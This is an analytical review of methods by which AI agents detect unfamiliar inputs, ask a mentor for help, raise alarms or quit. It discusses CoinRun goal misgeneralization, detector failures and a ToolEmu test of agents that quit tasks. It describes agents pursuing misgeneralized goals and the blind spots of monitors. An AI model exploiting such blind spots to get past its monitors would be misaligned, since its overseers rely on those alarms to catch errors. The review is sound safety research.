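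The commit-or-abstain algorithm of Liaw and Plaut has a similar problem, because it measures unfamiliarity by distance from the origin. If the n coordinates of an input are independent standard normal variables, nearly all inputs lie about √n from the origin, so whether the agent trusts an input depends mainly on n. In a run of a million steps, the agent trusts only inputs within 13.8 of the origin. With 100 coordinates, practically every input is about 10 from the origin and is trusted. With 250 coordinates, more than 99% of inputs fall outside the trusted region, and the agent almost always abstains.

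### Intrinsic dimension and prior data

In real images, unlike random static, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe how its members vary. A camera image of CartPole has 150,528 pixel values, but if only the cart and pole move, four numbers determine the whole image. Two of these are speeds, which would show up only as blur. Pope and colleagues argued in 2021 that real image datasets have a low intrinsic dimension.

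If the query bound held with the intrinsic dimension in place of n, an agent whose inputs have four intrinsic dimensions would ask for help at about 25% of a million steps instead of 99.995%. With 30 intrinsic dimensions, it would ask at 80%. So even an intrinsic dimension far smaller than the number of pixels can be too high for the guarantee to save much supervision.

I think a more serious difficulty is that the intrinsic dimension describes the data an engineer has already collected, and an unfamiliar input may differ from those data in a new direction. If a robot's camera never moved during training, the training images don't vary with the camera's position. A detector that keeps only the directions in which those images varied would discard much of the evidence that the camera has since moved.

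Some detectors therefore score an input by how much of its features such a projection fails to reproduce. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many detectors on several image datasets and found that detectors of this kind did best on fine-tuned vision transformers.

Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent data before it starts, which could significantly reduce the number of queries. A hospital archive might hold 100,000 X-rays for each action, each with a radiologist's decision. With that archive, about 60% of new states in the ten-dimensional cube would have a match on the first day. No archive would be large enough for the hundred-dimensional cube, so earlier data would help there only if real states cluster together.

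The archive also has to reflect one consistent mentor. If one radiologist left a 3.0 mm spot alone and another ordered a biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot, the agent would accept either action for a 3.05 mm spot. The regret bound wouldn't cover this case because it assumes local generalization holds for a single mentor policy.

### Confidence in a label is not familiarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better scoring method can't fix detectors based on ordinary classifiers. Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn how a dog differs from both. If a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck.

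A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify photographs of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, because the network's features for dogs were very similar to its features for cats.

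Output confidence fails in two ways as a test for unfamiliar inputs. It is low on many familiar ImageNet photographs because they show several objects, so more than one label is right. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, so the detectors did about as well as guessing on these pictures.

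These detectors could protect an agent by catching its mistakes, even if they can't tell whether an input comes from a new distribution, because low confidence can be a sign of a mistake. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were the best way to find misclassified images among familiar inputs. But a mistake on a familiar input often happens close to a state in which the mentor took the same action, where local generalization already limits the damage. The detector matters most for mistakes far from any such state, and a network can be confident when it is wrong, as it is on some of the pictures that Li and colleagues tested.

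Li and colleagues also tested several remedies, including training the network to give uncertain predictions on some unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests with new kinds of objects, but the network's accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%. An ask-for-help agent with such a network would make more mistakes whenever the lighting or the camera changed, so its regret bound would get worse.

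Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. For an agent, the "anything else" examples would have to resemble the dangerous situations it will meet, and the engineer may not know what those are.

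Some researchers instead train several networks and treat differences between their outputs as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The outputs differ when the training data fit more than one function. Adding familiar data makes the networks more alike, and their outputs may then become similar on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues tested a related Bayesian method and found that detection got worse as familiar data increased.

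### Features that erase differences

The dogs that the network confused with cats are an example of feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly the same features. To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their features. A real detector never gets unfamiliar examples in advance, so they reason that if even this classifier can't separate the two groups, no detector that uses the same features can.

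Li and colleagues applied this test to networks of increasing size, with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of other objects, as the unfamiliar data. Performance improved slowly with network size. Even DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, had an error above 5%, which means an AUROC below 0.95. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

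Features may also have the other defect Qian describes, where they contain the right information but the detector can't use it. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions among the features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that worked well for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the agent will encounter can't choose the right directions in advance.

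DUQ and SNGP are meant to prevent feature collapse by making the features preserve distances. One way to do this is to build the network from blocks that each add a small correction to their input. If the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1, a block changes the distance between any two inputs by at most 10%, so different inputs can't end up with the same features.

The guarantee weakens with depth, because 50 such blocks may shrink a distance to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of its original size. By the earlier bound for features that shrink distances by a factor c, one mistake could then add as much as 194Lε to the risk instead of Lε. These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better.

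A network that continuously maps its input values to a smaller number of features, such as 150,528 pixel values to 2,000 features, must give some different images identical features. It might still distinguish all the images that a camera could record, if those vary in few enough ways. However, preserving pixel distances between images isn't always desirable. A change in brightness can alter an image more than a distant pedestrian does, so an agent that preserved these distances perfectly would ask about the brightness and might overlook the pedestrian.

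A classifier trained for a long time often gives all training images of the same class nearly identical features and spaces the classes evenly apart, which is called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs based on class averages and class boundaries do better when this collapse is strong, while detectors based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data do better when it is weak.

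They then used measurements of neural collapse to predict which detectors would suit a new network, without showing the predictor any unfamiliar data for that network. The predictor learned from networks of one design (VGG-13) and produced shortlists for networks of another (ResNet-18). The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one overall was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. This is promising, but the comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the shortlist's best detector, and an agent's designer wouldn't know which one that is.

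### Why a likely input can still be unfamiliar

Generative models of familiar data can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though they seem better suited to the task than classifiers because they model the inputs themselves. Li and colleagues cite several works, including one by Nalisnick and colleagues, in which generative models rated unfamiliar images as *more likely* than the ones they were trained on.

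Even a density model with no errors can assign higher density to foreign inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. The foreign inputs lie closer to the centre, where the density of familiar data is highest. Under the familiar distribution, a typical foreign input has about e^37.5, or 10¹⁶, times the density of a typical familiar one. Yet familiar inputs almost never occur that close to the centre, because the region's volume is so small.

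A detector could instead check whether the density is *typical* of familiar data, and flag values that are too high as well as too low. This works in the example, but Li and colleagues warn that "typical" has several definitions, which lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

A better model of familiar data may even be a worse detector. In another of their examples, familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and foreign inputs are from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. If we move the model's mean far below 0, it fits the familiar data very badly, but it now flags larger numbers, and its AUROC rises to 0.92, the best that any score can achieve here. This works because the foreign numbers happen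 to be larger, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

Density also depends on how the inputs are measured. If a hospital records the area of each spot instead of its diameter, a spot that had a lower density than another can end up with a higher one, even though neither the spots nor their risks have changed.

Experiments with neural networks are consistent with these examples. Li and colleagues trained generative models of various sizes on photographs of faces. The models that fit the face photographs better weren't consistently better at identifying photographs of other things as unfamiliar. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, also failed badly at detecting unfamiliar images.

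### When detection is learnable

A detector has to learn from familiar data alone, and theorists have asked when this is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and foreign data.

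No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap in any way. Even if they never overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital colour images of 224 by 224 pixels meet this condition, but there are about 10^362,500 of them. An algorithm can in principle wait until it has seen nearly all the familiar inputs and then reject the rest. The early guarantees for agents with mentors relied on the same method, which is just as impractical here.

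Fang and colleagues are less pessimistic about narrower problems, where detection can be learnable if the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, so different situations need different detectors.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a detector can't always be learned from examples, even when familiar and foreign data don't overlap. This holds even if the number of examples can depend on the data and the detector need not be a neural network, and it disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many familiar distributions, and an input that is familiar under one may be foreign under another.

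Detection becomes learnable if a gap of more than a known distance τ separates the familiar data from the foreign data. Garov and Chaudhuri use an algorithm that accepts an input only if no foreign distribution consistent with the examples could have produced it. With a gap of τ, this amounts to accepting every input within τ of a familiar example. This is nearly the same check as in the ask-for-help rule, except that it ignores actions.

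This check also needs about as many examples. If the familiar data have a diameter of at most R, some finite number of examples is enough for every such distribution, but that number can grow like (R/τ)ⁿ in n dimensions. For R = 10τ and n = 10, it is on the order of 10 billion.

Detection is also learnable without a gap between familiar and foreign data if the two don't overlap and the density of either has a known limit on how abruptly it can change. In two or more dimensions, knowing that the familiar data fill a convex region is enough only if their distribution also has a density.

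These impossibility results are less damaging for an ask-for-help agent because it doesn't have to decide whether an input is familiar or foreign. If local generalization holds, wrongly accepting an input just outside the familiar region adds little risk, so the agent doesn't need a gap between familiar and foreign inputs. Without local generalization, the same mistake can be fatal, as in the cleanup script example, where a harmless state and a fatal one differ by a single character.

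### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

If an attacker can alter the agent's inputs, detecting the alteration may be nearly as hard as choosing the right action despite it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to alterations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to alterations up to half that size.

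Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an unaltered image x correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. We can build a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take an altered image z that lies within ε/2 of x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm. At least one exists, since x itself is among them.
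3. Output the label of the image found. It lies within ε of x, so without an alarm its label has to be correct.

The search takes far too much computation to be practical, but it needs no additional training data, so we can use the result to check claims about detectors. For example, a detector that kept 90% of CIFAR-10 images safe against changes of 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the record is 75.28%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Those detectors had probably not been tested against strong enough attacks, although such a classifier might exist.

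The exact distance in the ask-for-help rule is robust to small changes in the input. If an attacker moves an input by 0.01, its distance to any recorded state changes by at most 0.01. However, the rule needs an enormous number of recorded states when the state space has many dimensions. A detector based on a network's features can work with far less data, but a small change in the input may change the features a lot, and the attacker can choose the direction.

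Tramèr's result concerns deliberate attacks of limited size. It doesn't imply that a robot can't notice that its camera has moved.

### How many unfamiliar inputs detectors miss

Li and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar images on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They set the thresholds so that the detectors accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, detectors based on output confidence also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

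The results for text were worse. BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. The detectors missed more than 92% of the sentence pairs from one unfamiliar dataset (QNLI). On another (SNLI), they missed more than 95%, no better than a detector that accepted 95% of inputs at random.

Failing to flag an unfamiliar input is not always harmful. SNLI has the same task as the data BART was trained on, so the model may well have answered many of the missed pairs correctly. In such a case, an alarm would only make an agent send an unnecessary query. Li and colleagues make a similar point about medical images from a new hospital, where it is usually better for a network to process the images correctly than to flag every one.

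A detector's performance also depends on how unfamiliar the data are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted image datasets into near, middle and far groups, using distances computed with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between labels did best for near data, while detectors that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the data became more unfamiliar. The grouping is relative to the training data, so photographs of house numbers are in the middle group for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but in the far group for one trained on TinyImageNet. An engineer choosing one detector therefore needs some idea of what the agent will encounter.

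In the earlier example of an imperfect detector, the guarantee held only if the detector missed at most one in a thousand far-off mistakes. A miss rate of 60% is 600 times as high. The comparison is rough, because a detector may catch mistakes more or less often than it catches unfamiliar images in general.

The engineer can also make the detector stricter, so that the agent asks more often. To estimate the cost, suppose that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have normally distributed scores with the same spread:

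| AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones | Familiar inputs accepted when the detector misses 0.1% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 58% |
| 0.9996 | 0.1% | 95% |

If a detector misses 60% of unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold, the agent would have to ask about 96% of familiar inputs to meet the requirement. With an AUROC of 0.95, which looks good in a benchmark, the agent would still have to ask about 78% of them. By this estimate, even the linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on DINOv2's features, using examples of the unfamiliar images, would be too unreliable to save much supervision.

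Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and feature collapse can make the tradeoff worse. If 1% of unfamiliar inputs have exactly the same features as typical familiar ones, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs will also accept about 95% of those unfamiliar inputs. It will therefore miss at least about 0.95% of all unfamiliar inputs, nearly ten times the limit, however well it separates the rest.

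A low miss rate is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most one far-off mistake in a thousand, an engineer has to test it on about 3,000 such mistakes without a miss. The test cases also have to resemble the mistakes the agent will make after deployment, including those in situations nobody foresaw.

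## Experiments with agents that ask for help or stop

Researchers have let agents act in simulated environments with some way of asking a mentor, raising an alarm or quitting, because tests on fixed sets of images can't show whether an agent would ask for help in time. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and a request that comes after an irreparable error is useless. Benjamin Plaut, a co-author of both proofs about agents with mentors, also co-wrote three of these studies: the CoinRun experiment, the benchmark with 19 environments and the test of language models.

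### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used PPO, a common algorithm for learning by trial and error, to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in other places. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and 0 if it hit a monster or ran out of time. On these new levels, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the right.

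This is an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) for a system that keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one, even though its training rewarded the right behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and kept losing points, so it did worse than if it had stood still.

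To provide help in CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on the new levels and used it as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked, the mentor chose its action for one step. They compared five triggers for asking, all based on the first agent's output:

- the highest probability of any action is below a threshold;
- the highest raw score of any action is below a threshold;
- the probability of the action the agent has drawn is below a threshold;
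- the raw score of that action is below a threshold;
- the entropy of the action probabilities is above a threshold.

Unlike the ask-for-help rule, these triggers don't compare the proposed action with the mentor's earlier answers, and the agent doesn't learn from those answers. The experiment therefore tests novelty detectors in a moving agent, but not the theorem of Plaut and colleagues.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the agent's confidence on the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks for help when its confidence is lower than it was at 80% of training steps. On the new levels, it asked at about 20% of steps, and results were similar for the other percentiles. So the agent was about as confident overall as before, although the coin had moved.

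The agent did better with any of the five triggers than it did alone, even if it asked for help very rarely. The triggers didn't differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. A late request may still work in this game if the mentor can lead the agent back before time runs out.

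### Why asking at random worked as well

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible. It scores a new input as more unfamiliar the further it lands from the sphere's centre. One version received the raw game image and the other the agent's features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. The version using features clearly beat the five confidence triggers, while the one using raw images barely did.

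Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels for the raw version to detect it easily. A slightly brighter background may change the image more than the coin does, just as a change in brightness can affect an image more than a distant pedestrian does.

One agent asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever it saw. For the same number of requests, it did much better than the agents with confidence triggers and about as well as those with Deep SVDD.

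The likely reason is timing. Suppose a single request in the last 20 steps before the coin is enough for the mentor to steer the agent to it. An agent that asks at a random 10% of steps has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of making at least one request in that period. An agent that makes the same number of requests, all at the wall, makes none in that period.

Random asking works much less well if a single step decides the outcome. The same agent would ask at that step only 10% of the time, and to raise this to 99.9% it would have to ask at 99.9% of all steps. Its success in CoinRun therefore depends on having many chances to get help before it misses the coin.

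### Do the agent's features omit the coin?

To find out how good a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers on the new levels. Each was a policy that chose between the agent's action and the mentor's. A deployed agent couldn't have such a trigger, because its designers don't have the new levels in advance. Agents with either trigger did far better than agents using any other method, and better than the mentor alone.

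| Input to the trigger | Share of steps with a request when the coin was present | Share when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With raw images, the agent asked for help only when the coin was present. With features, it tended to ask near ledges, where the mentor could show it whether and how far to jump. Since the coin was often on a ledge in the new levels, this strategy worked well without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the features don't represent the coin at all.

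The inference is plausible because running to the right was enough to reach the coin in training, so tracking the coin separately would have helped the network little. The feature-based trigger also could have learned to use the coin's position, but apparently didn't.

But the evidence is indirect. If the features contained nothing related to the coin, the trigger's rate of help requests should be the same with and without it. The rate was more than twice as high without the coin, so the features must contain something that correlates with its presence, such as the layout of the level. The ledges don't fully explain why requests were more common without the coin. If the coin is often on a ledge, we might expect *more* requests when it is present, unless ledges are even more common in scenes without it.

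The features could also contain information about the coin in a form that is hard to use. Asking for help near ledges already worked well, so learning to extract the coin information as well may have added little. The detectors without access to the new levels can't show whether the features contain this information, because Deep SVDD did poorly even on raw images, which do show the coin.

A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is on the screen. If this classifier did no better than guessing while the same kind of classifier succeeded on the mentor's features, the inference would be much stronger. Trinh and colleagues report no such test.

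More varied training might prevent the problem. In another game studied by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples and used shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Those trained on 100-step episodes had encountered levels without monsters and switched to apples. Engineers still have to know what to vary, as with the robots trained on many camera views.

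### Nineteen environments with a mentor

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested whether the CoinRun results hold more widely, using three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent first mastered its training tasks without a mentor, then faced changed tasks with one available. At every step, a rule decided whether the agent or the mentor was in control, so control could return to the agent after the mentor had taken over.

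Danesh and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the agent's score for every step under the mentor's control. They varied the penalty between zero and the mentor's average reward per step, so at the highest penalty an agent that always asked for help scored about zero. Each method's final score combined its results across the different penalties.

It is hard to choose a threshold before seeing the changed tasks. Danesh and colleagues did this by rehearsing on the training tasks. They trained a deliberately weak agent on only a few of these tasks, had the fully trained agent act as the mentor, and kept the threshold that worked best. Methods tuned this way scored best in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the rehearsal requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and they excluded environments where they couldn't make the weak agent similar enough.

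The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. Confidence triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, but Deep SVDD on features had done better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. An engineer therefore can't choose a trigger based on its performance in one environment.

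As in CoinRun, Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers directly on the changed tasks. These did substantially better than the other methods in ten environments. Choosing the thresholds on the changed tasks instead of in the rehearsal made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. The main limitation was therefore the simple triggers, since a single threshold on confidence or novelty isn't enough to decide well when to ask.

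In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers trained on the changed tasks did better when their input included the raw observation than when it contained only the agent's features or output probabilities. This fits Trinh and colleagues' explanation for CoinRun, although raw observations may help for other reasons. The result also means that features were sufficient in a few environments.

### Alarms after a fault

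An agent may also need to detect faults in its sensors or motors. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a video game. A third of the way through a run, they introduced one of four faults: noisy sensors, missing sensor values, an abrupt shift in all readings, or a stuck motor.

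Their own detector, ACTI, applies two networks trained on normal runs to each transition between states. One predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the action. ACTI measures how much better one prediction fits than the other, compares this difference with its normal value at the same point in a run, and averages the deviation over 20 steps.

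"Irreversibility" here means this statistical difference between the two directions. It doesn't mean a transition causes permanent damage, so ACTI isn't a detector of catastrophes.

Mittag and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the usual way of testing such detectors, which compares scores before and after a fault. Scores often rise during a run even if nothing is wrong, so a detector can appear to work merely because time has passed. In runs without faults, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults for this reason. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty run with a normal run from the same starting conditions, at the same step.

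ACTI had the highest average AUROC on this test, 0.958, but its backward network had no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward network had practically the same AUROC, did better on a measure that accounts for how many alarms are correct, and raised the alarm 2.2 steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version and give the negative result as much weight as the high score.

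Including the action raised AUROC by only 0.010 and shortened the delay by about six steps. The paper attributes the small gain to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information. The faults in this experiment came from sensors and motors, but the ask-for-help rule has to catch wrong choices by a network that works normally, so the result doesn't show that the rule could ignore the proposed action.

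The delay matters more for avoiding catastrophe. On average, ACTI raised its first alarm 11.1 steps after the fault began. If each step with the fault carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk before the alarm would be about 10%. Averaging over fewer steps speeds up the alarm but makes it less accurate. For faults of medium severity, using one step instead of 20 cut the delay from 6.2 to 2.2 steps and lowered AUROC from 0.969 to 0.929.

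A high AUROC doesn't guarantee an early alarm. Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detectors raised an alarm at about 5% of normal steps. Random alarms at this rate would give a supervisor no information about faults, but the first would come, on average, about 20 steps after a fault. Ten of the 15 detectors took longer than that. One of the ten, based on statistics of recent observations, had an AUROC of 0.898 but a delay of 38.9 steps.

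ACTI can't prevent the first bad action because it needs to see the resulting state. It might also miss the problem in CoinRun. Moving the coin doesn't change how the character runs and jumps, so every transition may look normal until the agent has passed the coin.

### Predicting robot failures

Robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements fail in more varied ways, and researchers have built several detectors to warn of failures during a task.

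*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that estimates the probability of failure from the policy's internal features. It learns from successful and failed runs and also works on tasks absent from its training. The features therefore contain general information about success and failure, in contrast to what Trinh and colleagues inferred about their CoinRun agent. The difference may arise because these robot policies learned from much more varied data than an agent that has played only one game. Collecting failed runs to train the detector is no problem when the failure is a dropped cup, but it requires a realistic simulator when the error is irreparable.

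Sentinel, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes, needs only successful runs and a description of the task. It combines two checks:

- A robot policy often plans a short sequence of movements at once. Sentinel checks whether successive plans are consistent, because a robot that keeps changing its plan may hit something.
- A model that understands images and text watches a video of the robot and answers questions about its progress.

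*ActProbe* (2026) uses the consistency of plans and the size of the planned movements to predict failures. These signals work for a policy that becomes erratic, but they may miss one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. For example, the CoinRun agent's plan to keep running right would look consistent. Sentinel's second check could detect that the agent had left the coin behind, though perhaps only after it had done so.

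*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to warn of failure before the robot acts. One network estimates the current risk of failure from images, and a second predicts how the situation will change if the robot takes the proposed action. The system uses this prediction to estimate the future risk. Liu and colleagues report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, both in simulation and on real robots.

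*ReAP* is closer to the ask-for-help rule than the other detectors are, because its warning depends on the proposed action and can come before the agent takes it. But the rule relies on local generalization and a record of the mentor's actions, while *ReAP* relies on a learned prediction, which may be least accurate in the unfamiliar situations where a warning matters most.

### Language models that may quit

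An agent built on a language model can explain in words why it shouldn't continue. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether such agents would stop if told they could. They used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates software such as banking apps, patient records and door locks. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. For example, the user might ask the agent to let Alice Smith in for a delivery without giving enough information to identify her.

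Bonagiri and colleagues gave three instructions to 12 models, counting one model twice, with and without extended reasoning. The first instruction didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit at any time. The third said it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information to act safely, or didn't know enough to judge the consequences. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

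Merely allowing the agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These five models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Safety without a mention of quitting | Safety with the detailed instruction | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
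| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell slightly on average, but the change differed between proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, which is small compared with their gain of 0.64 in safety. The six open models quit much less often, and they gained about 0.04 in helpfulness but only 0.15 in safety.

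Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet remained almost as helpful even though it abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The rating model may also have given the agent some credit for sensibly explaining why it stopped. Since every task in ToolEmu contains a hidden risk, the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon harmless work.

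GPT-5, the newest model tested, was by far the safest when its prompt didn't mention quitting, so it had less room to improve. If later models resemble it, the instruction may help them less than it helped the tested models on average.

Quitting doesn't depend on local generalization. The model assesses its own situation without measuring its distance from earlier states, and it has no record of a mentor's actions. This can help with text, where distances are hard to define. For example, a model that correctly interprets `dry_run=0` as turning off the dry run can refuse to run the cleanup script.

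The disadvantage is that the same network proposes the action and judges whether it is dangerous. If the network overlooks the setting, it will run the script and have no reason to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues' results fit either possibility, because an improved average doesn't show which dangers the models still overlooked.

Agents can also ask for information out of habit rather than uncertainty. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables that it had to ask about. When they asked it to calculate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was.

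### Before or after the mistake

The studies differ most in when the agent asked for help, stopped or raised an alarm:

| Study | Timing | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, confidence triggers | Mostly after the agent had passed the coin | Average reward, which shows how often it got the coin |
| Trinh and colleagues, trigger trained on raw images of the new levels | While the coin was present | The same |
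| Danesh and colleagues | Average scores can't show this | Average reward minus a fee for help |
| Mittag and colleagues, ACTI | 11.1 steps after the fault, on average | Accuracy and delay of alarms |
| Liu and colleagues | The system can warn before an action | Accuracy and timeliness of warnings |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Early enough to raise the average safety rating | Average ratings of safety and helpfulness |

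CoinRun comes closest to measuring the probability of a single failure, because each run earns either 10 or 0. But an agent that has missed the coin may still be able to go back for it, so the results partly measure how well a mentor can repair mistakes.

The other averages are even less informative about rare disasters. In Danesh and colleagues' scoring, an agent that always earns 9.9 gets the same score as one that earns 10 in 99% of runs and nothing in the other 1%. Claude 4 Sonnet's average safety rating of 2.22 could include ratings of 0 on anywhere from 0% to 26% of its tasks.

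Shah and colleagues describe an irreparable error in a game without a mentor. An agent earns points by cutting down trees, which grow back faster if more of them are left. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the game. At first it rarely cuts any down, and there are usually about ten trees. As it becomes more skilful, it cuts them down faster than they grow back. In a version where trees can't grow back once they are all gone, it cuts them all down and can never recover.

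An agent that asked for help only when its rewards stopped would ask too late in this game. A detector that counted trees could react when only three were left, a number the agent had rarely seen. The detector would have to respond to the right quantity, here the number of trees, just as a detector in CoinRun would have to respond to the coin.

As with tests of detectors, even an experiment with no failures would not rule out rare ones. Trinh and colleagues used 1,000 CoinRun levels for each test, so observing no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such levels. For the 144 tasks in ToolEmu, the limit is about 2%.
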